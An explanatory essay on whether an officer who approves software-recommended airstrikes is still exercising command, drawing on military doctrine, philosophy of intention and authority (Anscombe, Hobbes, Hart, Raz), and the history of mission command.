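# Human agency and military command when data-driven systems make the judgements

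## What do command, control, agency and intention mean?

Military command is the authority by which one person directs others in war and answers for the result. For most of history commanders relied on scouts, staff officers and their own eyes for information. Armed forces now also use software that gathers sensor data, picks out possible targets and recommends what to do about them, sometimes within seconds. Often a person still has to approve the recommendation. Philosophers, military theorists and lawyers disagree about whether that person is still commanding, partly because each group uses some words in its own way.

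In a simple hypothetical case, an officer on duty in an operations room sees a building marked on the screen as a weapons store. Software has combined drone video with intercepted phone signals, ranked the building above eleven other candidates, estimated how many civilians are nearby, and proposed a bomb and a time. Trucks seem to be emptying the building, so the officer has about four minutes to decide. The officer reads the summary, looks at two still images, confirms that the building is not on the list of protected sites, and approves the strike, and an aircraft drops the bomb.

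The officer read, checked one list and gave an order that other people carried out. On the officer's behalf, the software had already chosen two images from many hours of video, treated the traffic at the building as a sign of weapons, and shown this building ahead of the other eleven. If any of the video was evidence against weapons, the officer never saw it.

Researchers on human-machine teaming divide automated work into four jobs: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) draws on that division to describe what AI agents do. In the plain case, the software acquired the information, analysed it and did most of the selecting, and the aircrew carried out the action. The officer had only a brief role between the software's work and the aircrew's,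 but it was the officer who gave the order.

### Command and control

Doctrine is an armed force's settled, written ideas about how to fight. *Command* (2024), a recent and detailed example from the Australian Defence Force, defines command as the authority that a commander lawfully holds over subordinates through rank or assignment. It breaks command into five elements: responsibility, authority and accountability, which are things a commander has, and decision-making and leadership, which are things a commander does.

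A commander's responsibility, authority and accountability depend on each other. Being responsible means being expected to perform a duty to an accepted standard. That expectation is fair only if the commander has the authority to act, and it means little unless the commander must answer for the outcome. Commanders may delegate authority to subordinates or staff, but they remain accountable for what follows, "regardless of their personal knowledge, contribution or fault". The doctrine illustrates this with a 2017 raid in Yemen in which an American serviceman died and the force lost an aircraft. General Joseph Votel, who headed US Central Command, told a Senate committee that he accepted responsibility for the raid, including between four and twelve civilian casualties.

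Of the items on the list, only decision-making is in doubt for the officer in the operations room. The officer was delegated the authority, has a duty and will answer for the strike, and the aircrew followed the officer's lead. Accountability doesn't settle whether the officer made a decision, because on the Australian account commanders are accountable whether or not they contributed anything. An army could therefore hold the right person to account for every strike without knowing whether that person had decided on any of them.

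Control is harder to define than command because the Australian Defence Force uses the word for both an authority and a process. It defines control as a commander's authority over part of what other organisations do, including some organisations not normally under that commander, together with responsibility for implementing orders. Command is also a kind of authority, which is one reason people confuse the two. In the same doctrine, the Australian Defence Force describes control as a process made up of direction, feedback, information and communication, and calls it more a science than an art.

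The habit of using "command" and "control" together adds to the confusion, according to *Clarifying Command* by Friedman and Garard (2020), two US Marine Corps officers. They trace how the abbreviation C2, for command and control, grew into C4ISR (which adds communications, computers, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance) and then into several versions of C5ISR, with no agreement on what the fifth C stands for. The longer abbreviations make a computer network look like part of command, but Friedman and Garard consider it only a means. They prefer "command and feedback", except in special cases such as nuclear weapons.

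Richard and colleagues draw a more usable distinction, in which command sets the intent and the starting conditions, and control changes the conditions as events unfold. On this basis, command is the exercise of authority to direct others towards an end, with responsibility for the result. Control is the set of structures and procedures by which people monitor, limit and correct the action they have directed. It includes the list of protected sites and the radio link that could have called the aircraft back. An army can have excellent control of this kind even when nobody properly decided to make the strike.

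Some critics object to defining command by lawful authority. An essay from the Australian Army Research Centre objects to the similar phrase "authority vested" because it makes command depend on formal recognition, although groups of humans fought under some system of command in the Stone Age. On this view, a good definition would identify the underlying mechanism. The defence scientists Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann look for it in creative human will. The objection has some force in the plain case, because the officer there has plenty of formal recognition.

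### Agency and intention

In the broadest sense, an agent is anything that changes something else, as acid does when it eats through metal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* instead uses the narrower sense that philosophers usually mean, the capacity to act intentionally. Acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason, so a rough test is whether the agent could say why it acted. Some philosophers think this is too demanding, because simple organisms seem to act without anything we would call a reason.

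Other fields use the word "agency" differently. Engineers call a program an agent when it pursues a goal without step-by-step instructions, whether or not it has reasons for what it does. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief, describes "distributed agency", spread over people and networked systems in many places. This is a fair description of how a modern strike comes about, but it does not identify who in the network could give a reason for the strike. For questions about command, the useful sense is the narrower one, in which agency is the capacity to act intentionally, for reasons one could give.

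"Intention" has three uses, which Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, separated at the start of a short book that philosophers of action still argue over.

- A person can intend to do something later. "I am going to strike the depot tonight" expresses an intention even if the speaker has not yet lifted a finger.
- A person can do something intentionally, as opposed to by accident or by reflex. The officer pressed "approve" intentionally. A sleeve brushing the key would have been another matter.
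- A person can act with a further intention. The officer approved the strike with the intention of keeping weapons from the front.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes the main task of the subject as explaining how the different forms of intention are related. Most philosophers now start from intention as a state of mind, largely because people can intend to do things they have taken no steps towards. Anscombe's followers start from the action instead.

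The officer's intentions formed at different times and had different sources. When the shift began, the officer had no intention about that building. The officer formed the intention to strike it and approved the strike within the same four minutes, after the software's proposal. The further intention, to keep weapons from the front, was the officer's own and predated the shift. But if asked "why that building?", the officer would give a reason the software supplied.

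This still leaves the approval intentional, since people routinely act on other people's reports, but it affects *which descriptions* of the act are intentional. Suppose you turn on a light and, without knowing it, alert a burglar. On the view that Anscombe and Donald Davidson made standard, you have done one thing, which is intentional as "turning on the light" and unintentional as "alerting the burglar". In the officer's case, suppose the building was a bakery and the trucks were carrying flour. The officer intentionally approved a strike on a building marked as a weapons store, and unintentionally had a bakery destroyed. Anscombe observed that a person who answers "I did not know I was doing that" rejects the question "Why?", and the officer could honestly give that answer. As software selects more of the facts, there may be more true descriptions of what officers do that the officers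 do not know.

### Decision support systems and autonomous weapons

The software in the plain case is a decision support system, which gathers data, makes predictions or proposes actions, and leaves formal approval to a person. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human action. This definition is close to the US Defense Department's, which *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) cites as the most often quoted. The paper adds that no definition is universally accepted and that autonomy comes in degrees.

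Decision support systems also vary widely. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) treats software that processes intelligence separately from software that nominates targets, because the two bring different problems. At the simple end, a program only maps who is where. Hepworth and colleagues grant that even this program influences what commanders think, but they point out that every piece of information influences whoever reads it. At the other end, systems propose whole courses of action. The United States announced one such system, Agent Network, in June 2026. Its AI agents are to scan intelligence continuously and present commanders with options.

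Even a system with a modest role may have more influence over command than it appears to. Richard and colleagues argue that an AI agent that chooses which sources to query acquires decision rights, meaning a share in settling who decides what, because its choice determines the information commanders must reason with. It can acquire this share without anyone deciding to grant it. A mapping program that chooses where to look therefore differs from one that displays everything it receives.

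At first glance, autonomous weapons are the more serious concern. According to a post on the law and policy blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the harm is direct when such a weapon misidentifies a target, whereas the risk of harm from decision support is indirect. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) compares the two technologies at length, including how each shapes the human role in decisions to use force.

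Decision support raises harder questions about *command* than autonomous weapons do. With an autonomous weapon, it is fairly clear who decided what, even if people disagree about whether that is acceptable. Someone activated the weapon for a certain area and period but did not choose the particular target. With decision support, a person approves each strike, so the record always shows a human decision, but it cannot establish whether the person actually made one.

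### The approver and the judge

Two roles need separate names here. The formal approver is the person whose consent the rules require. The operative judgement is the judgement that in fact settles what is done, whoever formally approves it. In a well-run headquarters with time to spare, one commander may supply both. In the plain case the officer was certainly the formal approver, and it is an open question where the operative judgement lay. (To say that it lay with the software is not to credit the software with a mind. Its output did the work that a person's judgement would otherwise have done.)

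An officer's judgement is operative if the officer would have stopped the strike had the software's proposal been wrong in a way that a competent person could detect, such as by targeting a bakery. How often the officer agrees with the software does not establish this. An officer who approves every proposal may have examined each one and found it sound, and an officer who rejects one in ten may be doing so at random to look careful.

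The idea that a signature may carry very little responsibility is older than the software. Wiseman, in *The Intended and Unintended Consequences of Intention*, recounts how Anscombe opposed Oxford's plan in 1956 to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The censor of St Catherine's, speaking for Truman, said that one could not hold a man responsible just because "his signature is at the foot of the order". Anscombe thought the remark not worth examining, and she was surely right about Truman, since even the censor admitted that the decision was his. An officer with four minutes and two images might be able to say what the censor could not say for Truman, that they signed the order but did not make the decision.

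Commanders have also long relied on facts that others have chosen. According to the Australian Defence Force, radar reports in the Battle of Britain went first to a filter room, where staff resolved conflicts between them before the operations staff built up the picture of the battle. Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding remained responsible for the whole system. But under Australian doctrine, staff should say what they believe to be true, explain what information means, and offer unpopular views. The commander must personally decide which information is critical and should not delegate that task. Software that determines what the officer needs to see may have taken over that choice as well.

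Data-driven immediacy is the condition in which sensor data reach decision-makers within minutes or seconds, already processed into options. Raw video arriving that quickly would overwhelm an officer, who would at least know that nobody had interpreted it yet, whereas a finished option looks as though somebody has. In the Australian scheme, processing turns data into information, analysis turns information into knowledge, and human judgement turns knowledge into understanding. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, want AI to condense field data on its way up to commanders. Commanders need this because they could not read it all, but condensing omits some of the data, and an officer with four minutes has little chance of finding out what was omitted.

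Some of the time pressure comes from the enemy, as when trucks are emptying a building, but some may come from the equipment. War on the Rocks' *Technology-Enabled Mission Command* warns that a network linking every sensor to every unit could "create an insatiable need for certainty and immediacy" if its builders care more about hardware than process. An officer may have to clear one proposal quickly because the next is already waiting, even if nothing the enemy is doing requires a quick decision.

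## What makes an instruction a command and not advice?

The officer in the operations room received a recommendation from the software and gave an order to the aircrew. The aircrew had a duty to carry out the order, but the officer was free to reject the recommendation. Someone who saw only the words might not have been able to tell the order from the recommendation, since both amount to "strike this building". Philosophers have studied how commands differ from advice since at least the seventeenth century, mostly to explain why anyone should obey a state.

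### Hobbes on will and benefit

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes says that people confuse commands with counsel (an older word for advice) because both use the imperative. They differ in the reason the speaker expects the hearer to act on. A person who commands says "do this" "without expecting other reason than the will of him that says it", while a person who counsels argues from the good that the action will do the hearer. "Take the coast road" is counsel from a friend who knows about roadworks inland, and a command from a colonel to a convoy.

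Hobbes thought that only commands can create obligations. People can have a duty to do what someone commands, for example because they have promised to obey, but they have no duty to follow counsel, because they alone suffer if they ignore it. If they promise in advance to follow it, "then is the counsel turned into the nature of a command".

Hobbes also argued that people who ask for advice are responsible for it if it turns out badly. By asking, they permit the counsellor to say what seems best, which makes them the "author" of the advice, so they cannot fairly punish it. The exception is advice to break the law, which the state may punish even if the adviser acted from ignorance. Hobbes held that subjects also author the commands they must obey, because by setting up a sovereign they author everything the sovereign does, and so they cannot accuse the sovereign of injustice. Modern armies,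 by contrast, hold commanders to account for their orders, but they agree with Hobbes about advice. An officer who takes staff advice is responsible for the decision, and is likewise responsible for a strike if the software only advises.

Hobbes reasoned that a command must serve the commander's own good, since everyone wills some good to themselves. A blog post, *Thomas Hobbes on Counsel vs. Command* (2025), points out that this is hard to square with his own example, the Ten Commandments, because God presumably loses nothing when people disobey. The post finds a simpler distinction in Hobbes's earlier book *De Cive*: people follow advice for reasons in the matter itself, and follow a command because the person giving it wills it. This distinction also suits armies better, because an officer who orders a strike usually gains nothing by it, and analysts who recommend a target aren't trying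 to do the officer a favour. An instruction to strike works as a command when the person acts because of who gave it, and as advice when they act because of something about the target.

### Hart on orders that end deliberation

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *Commands and Authoritative Legal Reasons* (1982), built a theory on Hobbes's remark about will. He was arguing against Jeremy Bentham, who had treated a command as a statement that the speaker wants something done. For Hart the important thing is how the commander means the hearer to take it. The commander wants the hearer to accept the commander's will as a guide in place of the hearer's own, and so to stop deliberating about the merits. (The philosopher Abraham Roth goes further and holds that one person can act directly on another's intention.)

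Hart calls the kind of reason a command gives peremptory, a term from Roman law, where it marked steps that closed off further argument. A peremptory reason differs from a very strong one because a soldier who judged that an order outweighed the objections would have had to weigh them, which the commander meant to prevent. Threats of punishment are a fallback for hearers who do not take the order as intended and weigh it anyway.

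Commands also give what Hart calls content-independent reasons. A commander may tell one soldier to dig a trench, another to keep silent and a third to march north. The actions have nothing in common, yet the commander means each soldier to treat the order itself as a reason to do what it requires. By contrast, if you shut a window because you are cold, your reason depends on what shutting it achieves. Gur reports that legal theorists still disagree about whether content-independence is a useful idea. It describes military orders well if one allows for limits, and Hart notes that people may recognise someone's orders only within certain areas of conduct.

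On this account, software cannot, strictly speaking, command. A commander must intend the hearer to act, and to do so partly because they recognise that intention. Hart contrasts telling a person to jump with making them jump by shouting "Boo!". Software that ranks buildings has no such intentions, unless the term "intention" is used very loosely.

But Hart went on to argue that peremptory, content-independent reasons can exist without a command. Courts treat local custom as binding although nobody ordered it. It binds because people in the legal system recognise it as settling what to do and hold others to it. Their motives can be ordinary, such as training, a wish to do as others do, or reluctance to work out afresh each time whether to obey. The same could happen in a headquarters. If every shift treats the top-ranked target as settled and rebukes officers who don't, the ranking has the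 standing of an order even though nobody gave one.

### Raz on authority as a service

Hart explains what it is to treat someone's word as an order, and Joseph Raz asks when people ought to do so. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is probably the most influential modern theory of legitimate authority.

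On Raz's account, as Kirby (2017) explains in *The Service Conception*, a legitimate directive gives the hearer a reason to act as directed and a reason not to act on considerations against doing so. Raz also holds that the directive replaces the reasons behind it, as Himma explains in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me*. If a commander has weighed the danger to civilians and ordered a platoon to hold fire, a soldier who treats that danger as a further reason to hold fire, in addition to the order, has counted it twice.

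Authority of this kind has to meet three conditions.

- Hearers do better at acting on the reasons they already have if they try to follow the directives than if they work things out for themselves. Raz calls this the normal justification thesis.
- The matter is one where acting rightly is more important than deciding for oneself.
- The authority bases its directives on its own attempt to weigh the reasons that already apply to the hearers.

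An engineer leading soldiers across a minefield meets all three conditions. The soldiers already have a reason not to step on a mine, and the engineer has chosen the path with their safety in mind. They can avoid the mines better by walking in the engineer's footprints than by studying the ground themselves. Nobody needs to express themselves through their choice of route.

Kirby asks whether a fourth condition is needed, that the hearers reliably believe the other three hold. He finds support for both answers in Raz's writings, though Raz wrote in 2006 that "to exist authorities must be knowable".

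### When a recommendation works as a command

A targeting recommendation has the form of advice. It concerns a particular building, usually comes with some supporting facts, and leaves the decision to the officer. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, doubt that military AI will remain an adviser for long. They expect teams in which AI directs people to defeat teams in which people direct machines, partly because software is improving faster at choosing targets than robots are at loading guns or clearing buildings. They give the example of a US Army headset that puts tactical data in front of a soldier's eyes. If an AI assistant marks a figure as a threat, using sensors the soldier has no access to, a soldier who disagrees risks the squad's lives. They argue that such advice will eventually have the "psychological, or even normative and institutional, force of orders".

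An instruction can have psychological, normative or institutional force. Psychological force is close to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without the checking it needs. Normative force means that overriding the system would be wrong, and institutional force means that the army expects people to comply. A recommendation could acquire some of each under three conditions.

One feature that makes an instruction a command is that it comes without reasons anyone can test. Hobbes required good counsellors to reason firmly and speak plainly, and he advised hearing them one at a time so that the listener could interrupt and question their reasons. An officer can't question a figure of 87 per cent beside a building. The same figure could appear beside a bakery or a bunker, so an officer who acts on it alone would do the same thing whatever the building was. For that officer,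 the figure is a content-independent reason. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) makes the related point that human decision-makers, as autonomous people, need reasons for what they do. Showing the officer two still images helps only if the officer can tell from them whether the system is wrong.

Another condition that makes a recommendation a command is that refusing it requires a justification and accepting it doesn't. Suppose an officer can approve a strike with one key but has to write a paragraph to reject it. If the officer approves and the building turns out to be a bakery, they can say they followed the system, but if they reject the strike and weapons from the building later kill people, there is a written record that they overruled it. Hobbes said that nobody has a duty to follow counsel because only the person who refuses it suffers, but here the person who refuses also has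 to answer to somebody else.

Lack of time cuts off deliberation, much as Hart's peremptory reason does. A commander intends an order to have this effect, but a four-minute limit has it regardless of anyone's intentions.

None of these is enough alone. An officer who gets no reasons but has an hour can ask for the full video, and an officer with no time can let the trucks go if nobody will ask why. The consequences of refusing probably matter most, because without them an officer who complies is only trusting the system blindly, not obeying it. A tourist who follows a phone through a strange city has little time and sees no reasons, but isn't under orders. Long-haul truck drivers, by contrast, have to explain leaving their route. Sparrow and Henschke describe how logistics software assigns their routes, monitors their driving, and may penalise them automatically.

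A driver who follows a company's software is obeying the company, which gives its orders through the software. In the same way, a red light has authority only because the law requires motorists to stop at it. An army that tells officers to follow a system's advice unless they can show it is wrong has turned counsel into command, as Hobbes described, by agreeing in advance to follow that advice. The command comes from whoever wrote the rule. That person has taken over part of the decision about every building the system will propose, without having seen any of them.

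### Would a reliable system have authority over an officer?

So far, any authority the system has comes from others. Raz's theory might give it authority of its own, because his normal justification thesis is about results. If officers do better by following the system than by relying on their own judgement, the system seems to meet the thesis's condition.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out the argument from track records, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose a system and an officer each judge whether 100 buildings are weapons stores. The system is right about 90 and the officer, working alone, is right about 80. Both are right about 72, only the system is right about 18, only the officer is right about 8, and both are wrong about 2. An officer who always defers to the system gets 90 right. One who overrides it at every disagreement corrects 8 of its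 errors but replaces 18 of its correct answers with wrong ones, and so gets 80 right.

Overriding the system helps only if the officer can pick out a group of the 26 disagreements in which the officer is right more than half the time. If the officer overrides it in just six cases, where a patrol has sent a report that the software never received, and is right in five of them, the score rises to 94.

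This is roughly why Lange rejects the view that a reliable system's output should replace the user's own reasons. He would have users defer by default but think again when the question lies outside the area where the system has proved itself, when there are signs of bias or recurring error, when a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or when the user has evidence that the system probably did not consider. *Against Deference to Authority* reaches a similar conclusion about obeying the state. It argues that an automatic habit of obedience that people can still break is likely to produce better results than setting their own reasons aside. But spotting exceptions takes time and attention. An officer with four minutes may be no better than chance at it, and would then do better to simply defer, as Raz's theory recommends.

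All this concerns what the officer should believe. Cyr (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, uses Raz's theory to separate theoretical authorities, which give reasons to believe something, from practical authorities, which give reasons to act. Whether to strike the building depends on more than what is in it. The officer must also consider how many civilian deaths destroying the weapons could justify, whether the law permits the attack and whether it helps the campaign. A good record at recognising weapons stores does not show that the system can answer those questions. The system also fails Raz's requirement to weigh the reasons that apply to the officer, since it has weighed only some of them. Designers can add more reasons, such as an estimate of nearby civilians, but somebody still has to decide how much each one counts.

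Even the narrow record may be hard to establish. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) notes that researchers can measure the accuracy of medical software in randomised trials, and that doctors generally want what their patients want. The paper doubts that many other uses of AI are like this. Targeting is unlike medicine because there may be no way to find out after a strike what the building held. If authorities must be knowable, the officer needs some way to learn that the system is good enough, which a testing agency might provide. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, criticises Raz's theory over this requirement.

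A thoroughly tested system could still pass Raz's test on a narrow question, and his critics would say that this counts against the test. They object that being right more often doesn't give anyone a right to give orders, and Himma puts this objection in the full title of his essay. Suppose a retired general visiting the operations room judges targets better than anyone on duty. The officer would be foolish not to listen, but the general can't order the aircraft to do anything. Hobbes also treated even expert guidance as counsel rather than command. He held that where there are infallible rules, as in geometry, nobody's experience can equal the counsel of a person who knows the rule.

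*The Role of Authority* makes the objection general: being able to do what an authority does is not enough to have authority. Stephen Darwall goes further. Star and Delmas, in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, discuss his proposal that authority is second-personal, meaning that it depends on claims and demands that people can make of one another. On that view a system that makes no claims on anyone has no authority, however accurate it is. (Star and Delmas themselves prefer a thinner definition, on which practical authority is simply authority over action and not belief.)

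The objection is especially strong in armies, which assign authority by rank and appointment, not by accuracy, so that everyone knows whose orders to follow. A captain's order binds a sergeant even when the sergeant knows the ground better.

The other reply to Raz draws on his own second condition, that some matters are for people to decide themselves. Raz is thinking of the value of shaping one's own life, for example by choosing a career. That value is a poor reason to leave a strike decision to an officer, because people near the target would rightly object to a less accurate decision made for the sake of the officer's self-expression.

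Better grounds may lie in how the decision affects other people, and Sparrow and Henschke consider two. A Kantian might argue that machines cannot respect people as ends in themselves. Someone in the republican tradition of political philosophy might argue that a machine's power over people is always arbitrary, because machines can't take part in giving and asking for reasons. Sparrow and Henschke reply that human commanders also use soldiers for larger purposes and sometimes cannot justify an order to those who carry it out, and that soldiers arguably accepted this when they enlisted. Sparrow and Henschke nevertheless remain uneasy about machines sending people to their deaths.

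The reply works better for soldiers than for the people in the building, who never enlisted. Those people, or their families, can demand to know why it happened and who had the right to decide it. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* argues that showing a decision to be correct doesn't show how the powerful reached it or whether they had the authority to make it. So even a perfect record wouldn't tell the families who had the right to decide, and an army would have to answer that by naming a person.

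### Directives and design

Commands and advice are both addressed to someone who can understand them and decide what to do. One can also direct people without addressing them. In *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency*, Lucy (2024) compares law with what Roger Brownsword calls technological management, which makes unwanted actions impossible through automation or the design of products and places.

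Law depends on its audience being able to reason, whereas a fence works on anything that can't get over it. The usual example is speeding. Lawmakers announce a limit, set a penalty and catch some of the people who ignore the limit. Drivers can understand the limit, think about it and break it. An engineer can get the same result by building cars that cannot exceed the limit, and then drivers don't need to know that there is one. Lucy remarks that he could command the trees in his garden to drop their leaves on 14 October, but it would be silly because trees can neither understand the command nor act on it.

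Lucy thinks that a general move from law to design would leave people with less agency, and he tries to show that this loss can be measured. He borrows Hillel Steiner and Ian Carter's method for measuring freedom, which divides the number of actions on a list that a person is free to do by the number they are either free or unfree to do. Suppose the officer's screen once offered five actions: approving, rejecting, opening the full video, viewing the other eleven candidates and referring the case upwards. A redesign that removes the video and the other candidates cuts the score from five out of five to three out of five. But as Lucy acknowledges, Carter leaves out refraining from action, which may be the most important option for an officer with a strike to approve.

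Lucy argues that even if the agency people lose moves to machines, this does not make up for the loss. His reason is that people have value in themselves, while tools are valuable only for their use. He accepts that automated systems can count as agents in a thin sense, since they observe their surroundings and act on what they observe.

A harder objection is that the lost options are often bad ones. A lock that stops aircraft from releasing bombs over a hospital removes an option that hardly anyone would want back. Lucy suggests that agency might be worth having even when people use it badly, but that is hard to accept when using it badly means bombing a hospital. It seems better to admit that some locks are good, and to ask what a design prevents and whether its users know. The hospital lock prevents a killing, and an officer can know exactly what it does. A screen that leaves out the other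 eleven buildings makes one particular killing more likely, and the officer may not notice that anything is missing.

Decision support combines the two ways of directing people. It gives the officer a proposal, which the officer can reject, but the choice of images is part of the design and was made before there was anything to accept or reject. A soldier who gets a bad order knows that someone gave it, and can query, refuse or report it. But if the chosen images left out video of flour going into the trucks, the officer had no order to refuse, because nobody had ordered the officer to ignore that video.

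## What do military theorists say a commander does?

The aircrew must obey the officer because of the officer's rank, but rank doesn't determine what the officer should do in the four minutes before giving the order. Most military theorists who have written about this begin with how little a commander can know.

### Clausewitz on uncertainty and friction

Later theorists of command usually start from Clausewitz's *On War*, an unfinished study from the 1820s. Clausewitz estimated that uncertainty hides three-quarters of the things on which action in war depends, and he didn't think more reports would necessarily help. News reaches a commander a piece at a time, and one piece may raise doubts about the plan without justifying a new one. For example, if the officer in the operations room learns that the trucks belong to a flour merchant, the officer knows more but is less sure what to do.

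Even a commander who knows what to do has trouble getting it done. Clausewitz called the cause friction and illustrated it with a traveller who expects to cover the last two stages of a day's journey in the evening, which is easy with good horses on a main road. But the next station has no horses, or only bad ones, the country is hilly, and night falls, so the traveller is glad to find even a poor bed. In war, fog can stop a report from reaching the general, and rain can turn a three-hour march into an eight-hour one. A battalion is made up of individuals, even though it appears on a plan as a single object, and the least important of them can delay it.

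Electronic communications have friction of their own. In June 1967, during the war between Israel and Egypt, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered the naval ship Liberty to move further from the coast. Curts and Campbell (2006) report in *Rethinking Command & Control* that the Joint Chiefs sent five high-priority messages over a worldwide command network, and that none arrived for more than 13 hours. By then Israeli aircraft and patrol boats had attacked the ship, apparently by mistake, and killed 34 Americans.

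Clausewitz thought that a commander needs two qualities to cope with all this. One is coup d'oeil (French for a glance), the ability to grasp quickly a truth that an ordinary mind would miss or would find only after long study. The term first meant an eye for ground and timing, but Clausewitz extended it to any sound judgement made in action. This ability is partly a gift, but experience also trains judgement. An officer who has seen enough of war can tell that a certain move won't work without having to reason it out.

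The other quality is resolution, which Clausewitz described as courage in the face of responsibility rather than danger. He noted that some very clever people can never make up their minds. He also did not count people who act at once without thinking as resolute, because resolution means overcoming doubts and they have none. He observed that some officers are decisive in junior posts but lose this quality after promotion, when they can see the dangers of a wrong decision.

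*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* points out that coup d'oeil means understanding a situation, not choosing what to do. Software that marks a building as a weapons store gives the officer a quick understanding of this kind, right or wrong, but the officer still has to supply the resolution. By Clausewitz's standard, an officer who feels no doubt and approves because the score is high has not shown resolution either.

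### Mission command and its history

If commanders can't see most of what is happening, they can leave more of the decisions to people who can. In this style of command, called mission command, the commander sets the aim and explains the reason for it, and subordinates choose the method. Western armies mostly trace it to Prussia, where military writers began calling it *Auftragstaktik* in the 1890s.

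In *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, the historian David Stahel dates the beginnings of mission command to 1858, when Prince William became regent and appointed Albrecht von Roon to reorganise the army. A cabinet order required generals to oppose "premature intervention by superiors", on the grounds that it stopped officers from learning independence and took the joy out of their service. Prince Friedrich Karl applied the order in his corps. He recorded a story in which a general rebuked a staff officer for calmly carrying out an order, telling him that the king had made him a staff officer so that he would know when to disobey.

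New breech-loading rifles gave the reform a practical purpose. They made advancing in columns far deadlier, so troops spread out and officers at the front had to decide more for themselves. In the wars of German unification, between 1864 and 1871, junior officers often acted without waiting for orders and sometimes made up for their superiors' mistakes. Opponents of the reform, known as normal-tacticians, wanted uniform formations and binding rules because they thought a modern infantry attack was too complicated to leave to everyone's initiative. The army rejected their view in its 1888 field manual, but the argument continued until German officers had studied the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War. The army then confirmed the reform in its 1906 drill regulations.

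Historians doubt how far German officers practised what the regulations taught. An account of the First World War in Task & Purpose describes German command as authoritarian and centralised by default, with only a few months of *Auftragstaktik*. For the Second World War, Stahel relies on Marco Sigg's study of three divisions, in which junior commanders seldom acted without consulting a superior. Radio and the habit of leading from the front let senior officers supervise them closely. A German training document of 1944 put deviation from orders at 5 per cent. Sigg's divisions were mostly defending on the Eastern Front, so a study of attacking units might have found more independence. But Rickard (2022), in *The Full Will of the Commander*, also argues that German commanders controlled their subordinates more than is usually claimed.

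Sigg found the opposite fault in senior German officers, some of whom went well beyond their orders out of ambition and rivalry. Anthony King, a professor of war studies, gives the example of Erwin Rommel in Task & Purpose's *4 Myths Of Mission Command Everyone Should Reconsider*. In France in 1940, Rommel ignored his superiors' intentions and gave his own subordinates very little freedom, taking over from his regimental commanders at moments of crisis, though admirers often hold him up as a model of mission command. Stahel concludes that there was never a golden age of *Auftragstaktik*.

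Between the wars, some German officers argued that units at the front needed less independence once a general could talk to them by radio, since independence had only been a remedy for bad communications. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* quotes a similar American prediction from 1996, that mission command would disappear with the last non-digital company command.

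The idea has survived at least in doctrine. NATO defines mission command as a philosophy of "centralised, clear intent with decentralised execution", which describes what to do "without necessarily prescribing the 'how'". The same paper objects that the concept is "rather empty" if commanders delegate only the execution, since even the Russian army, with its rigid system of detailed orders, does that. The objection is a little harsh, because a commander who leaves out the method does leave subordinates something to decide, although the word "necessarily" allows commanders to prescribe the method whenever they like. The paper proposes that superiors should centralise the intent and as little else as possible, so that subordinates make decisions as well as carrying them out.

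By that test, the proposal on the officer's screen looks more like a detailed order than a mission order. A mission order would have told the officer to keep weapons from reaching the front, and why, and left the officer to choose the building, the bomb and the time. The software had already filled in all three.

### Van Creveld on the quest for certainty

Van Creveld (1985) argued in *Command in War* that an army short of information can keep up its performance only by processing more information or by organising itself to need less. Mission command reduces the amount of information an army needs, while targeting software lets it process more.

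In the 1990s, the US Marine Corps built its doctrine on the choice between mission command and detailed command. *Command and Control Theory*, a chapter of its manual, describes detailed command as an attempt to remove uncertainty with a powerful system for handling information. This tends to be slow, because reports have to reach the top before orders can come down. The Marines accept detailed command for technical procedures but prefer mission command for fighting, because mission command lowers "the degree of certainty that we need".

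Van Creveld, an Israeli military historian, described the history of command "from Plato to NATO" as "an endless quest" for certainty, which armies did not achieve. He studied campaigns from Napoleon's at Jena to the American war in Vietnam and found that inventions such as the telegraph, the radio and the helicopter gave commanders new limitations along with new possibilities.

In Vietnam, helicopters let senior officers watch a battle from above, which tempted them to do the junior officer's job. A company commander in a firefight might have the battalion commander circling overhead, the brigade commander a thousand feet or so higher, and the division commander above that. *Re-conceptualizing Command and Control* (Pigeau and McCann, 2002) quotes this description as a warning that technology encourages over-control.

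According to Archambault (2015), in *Command in War worth another look*, van Creveld considered technology essentially neutral and thought commanders succeeded when they understood the limits of the technology they had. But more information brings more specialists to handle it, and staffs then tend to draw decisions towards the centre. Archambault, a US Army officer who reread van Creveld's *Command in War* before taking over a battalion, concluded that good commanders have to resist this centralisation.

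More information hasn't brought certainty, partly because people can't get through it all. The Strategy Bridge's *The Myth of Mission Command* reports that in both the 1991 Gulf War and the 1999 air war over Kosovo, planners needed 72 to 96 hours to complete an air tasking order, the document that assigns aircraft to missions. This was longer than before, despite better sensors and faster computers. The Marines' manual warns, in its chapter *The Nature of Command and Control*, that too much information is as bad as too little.

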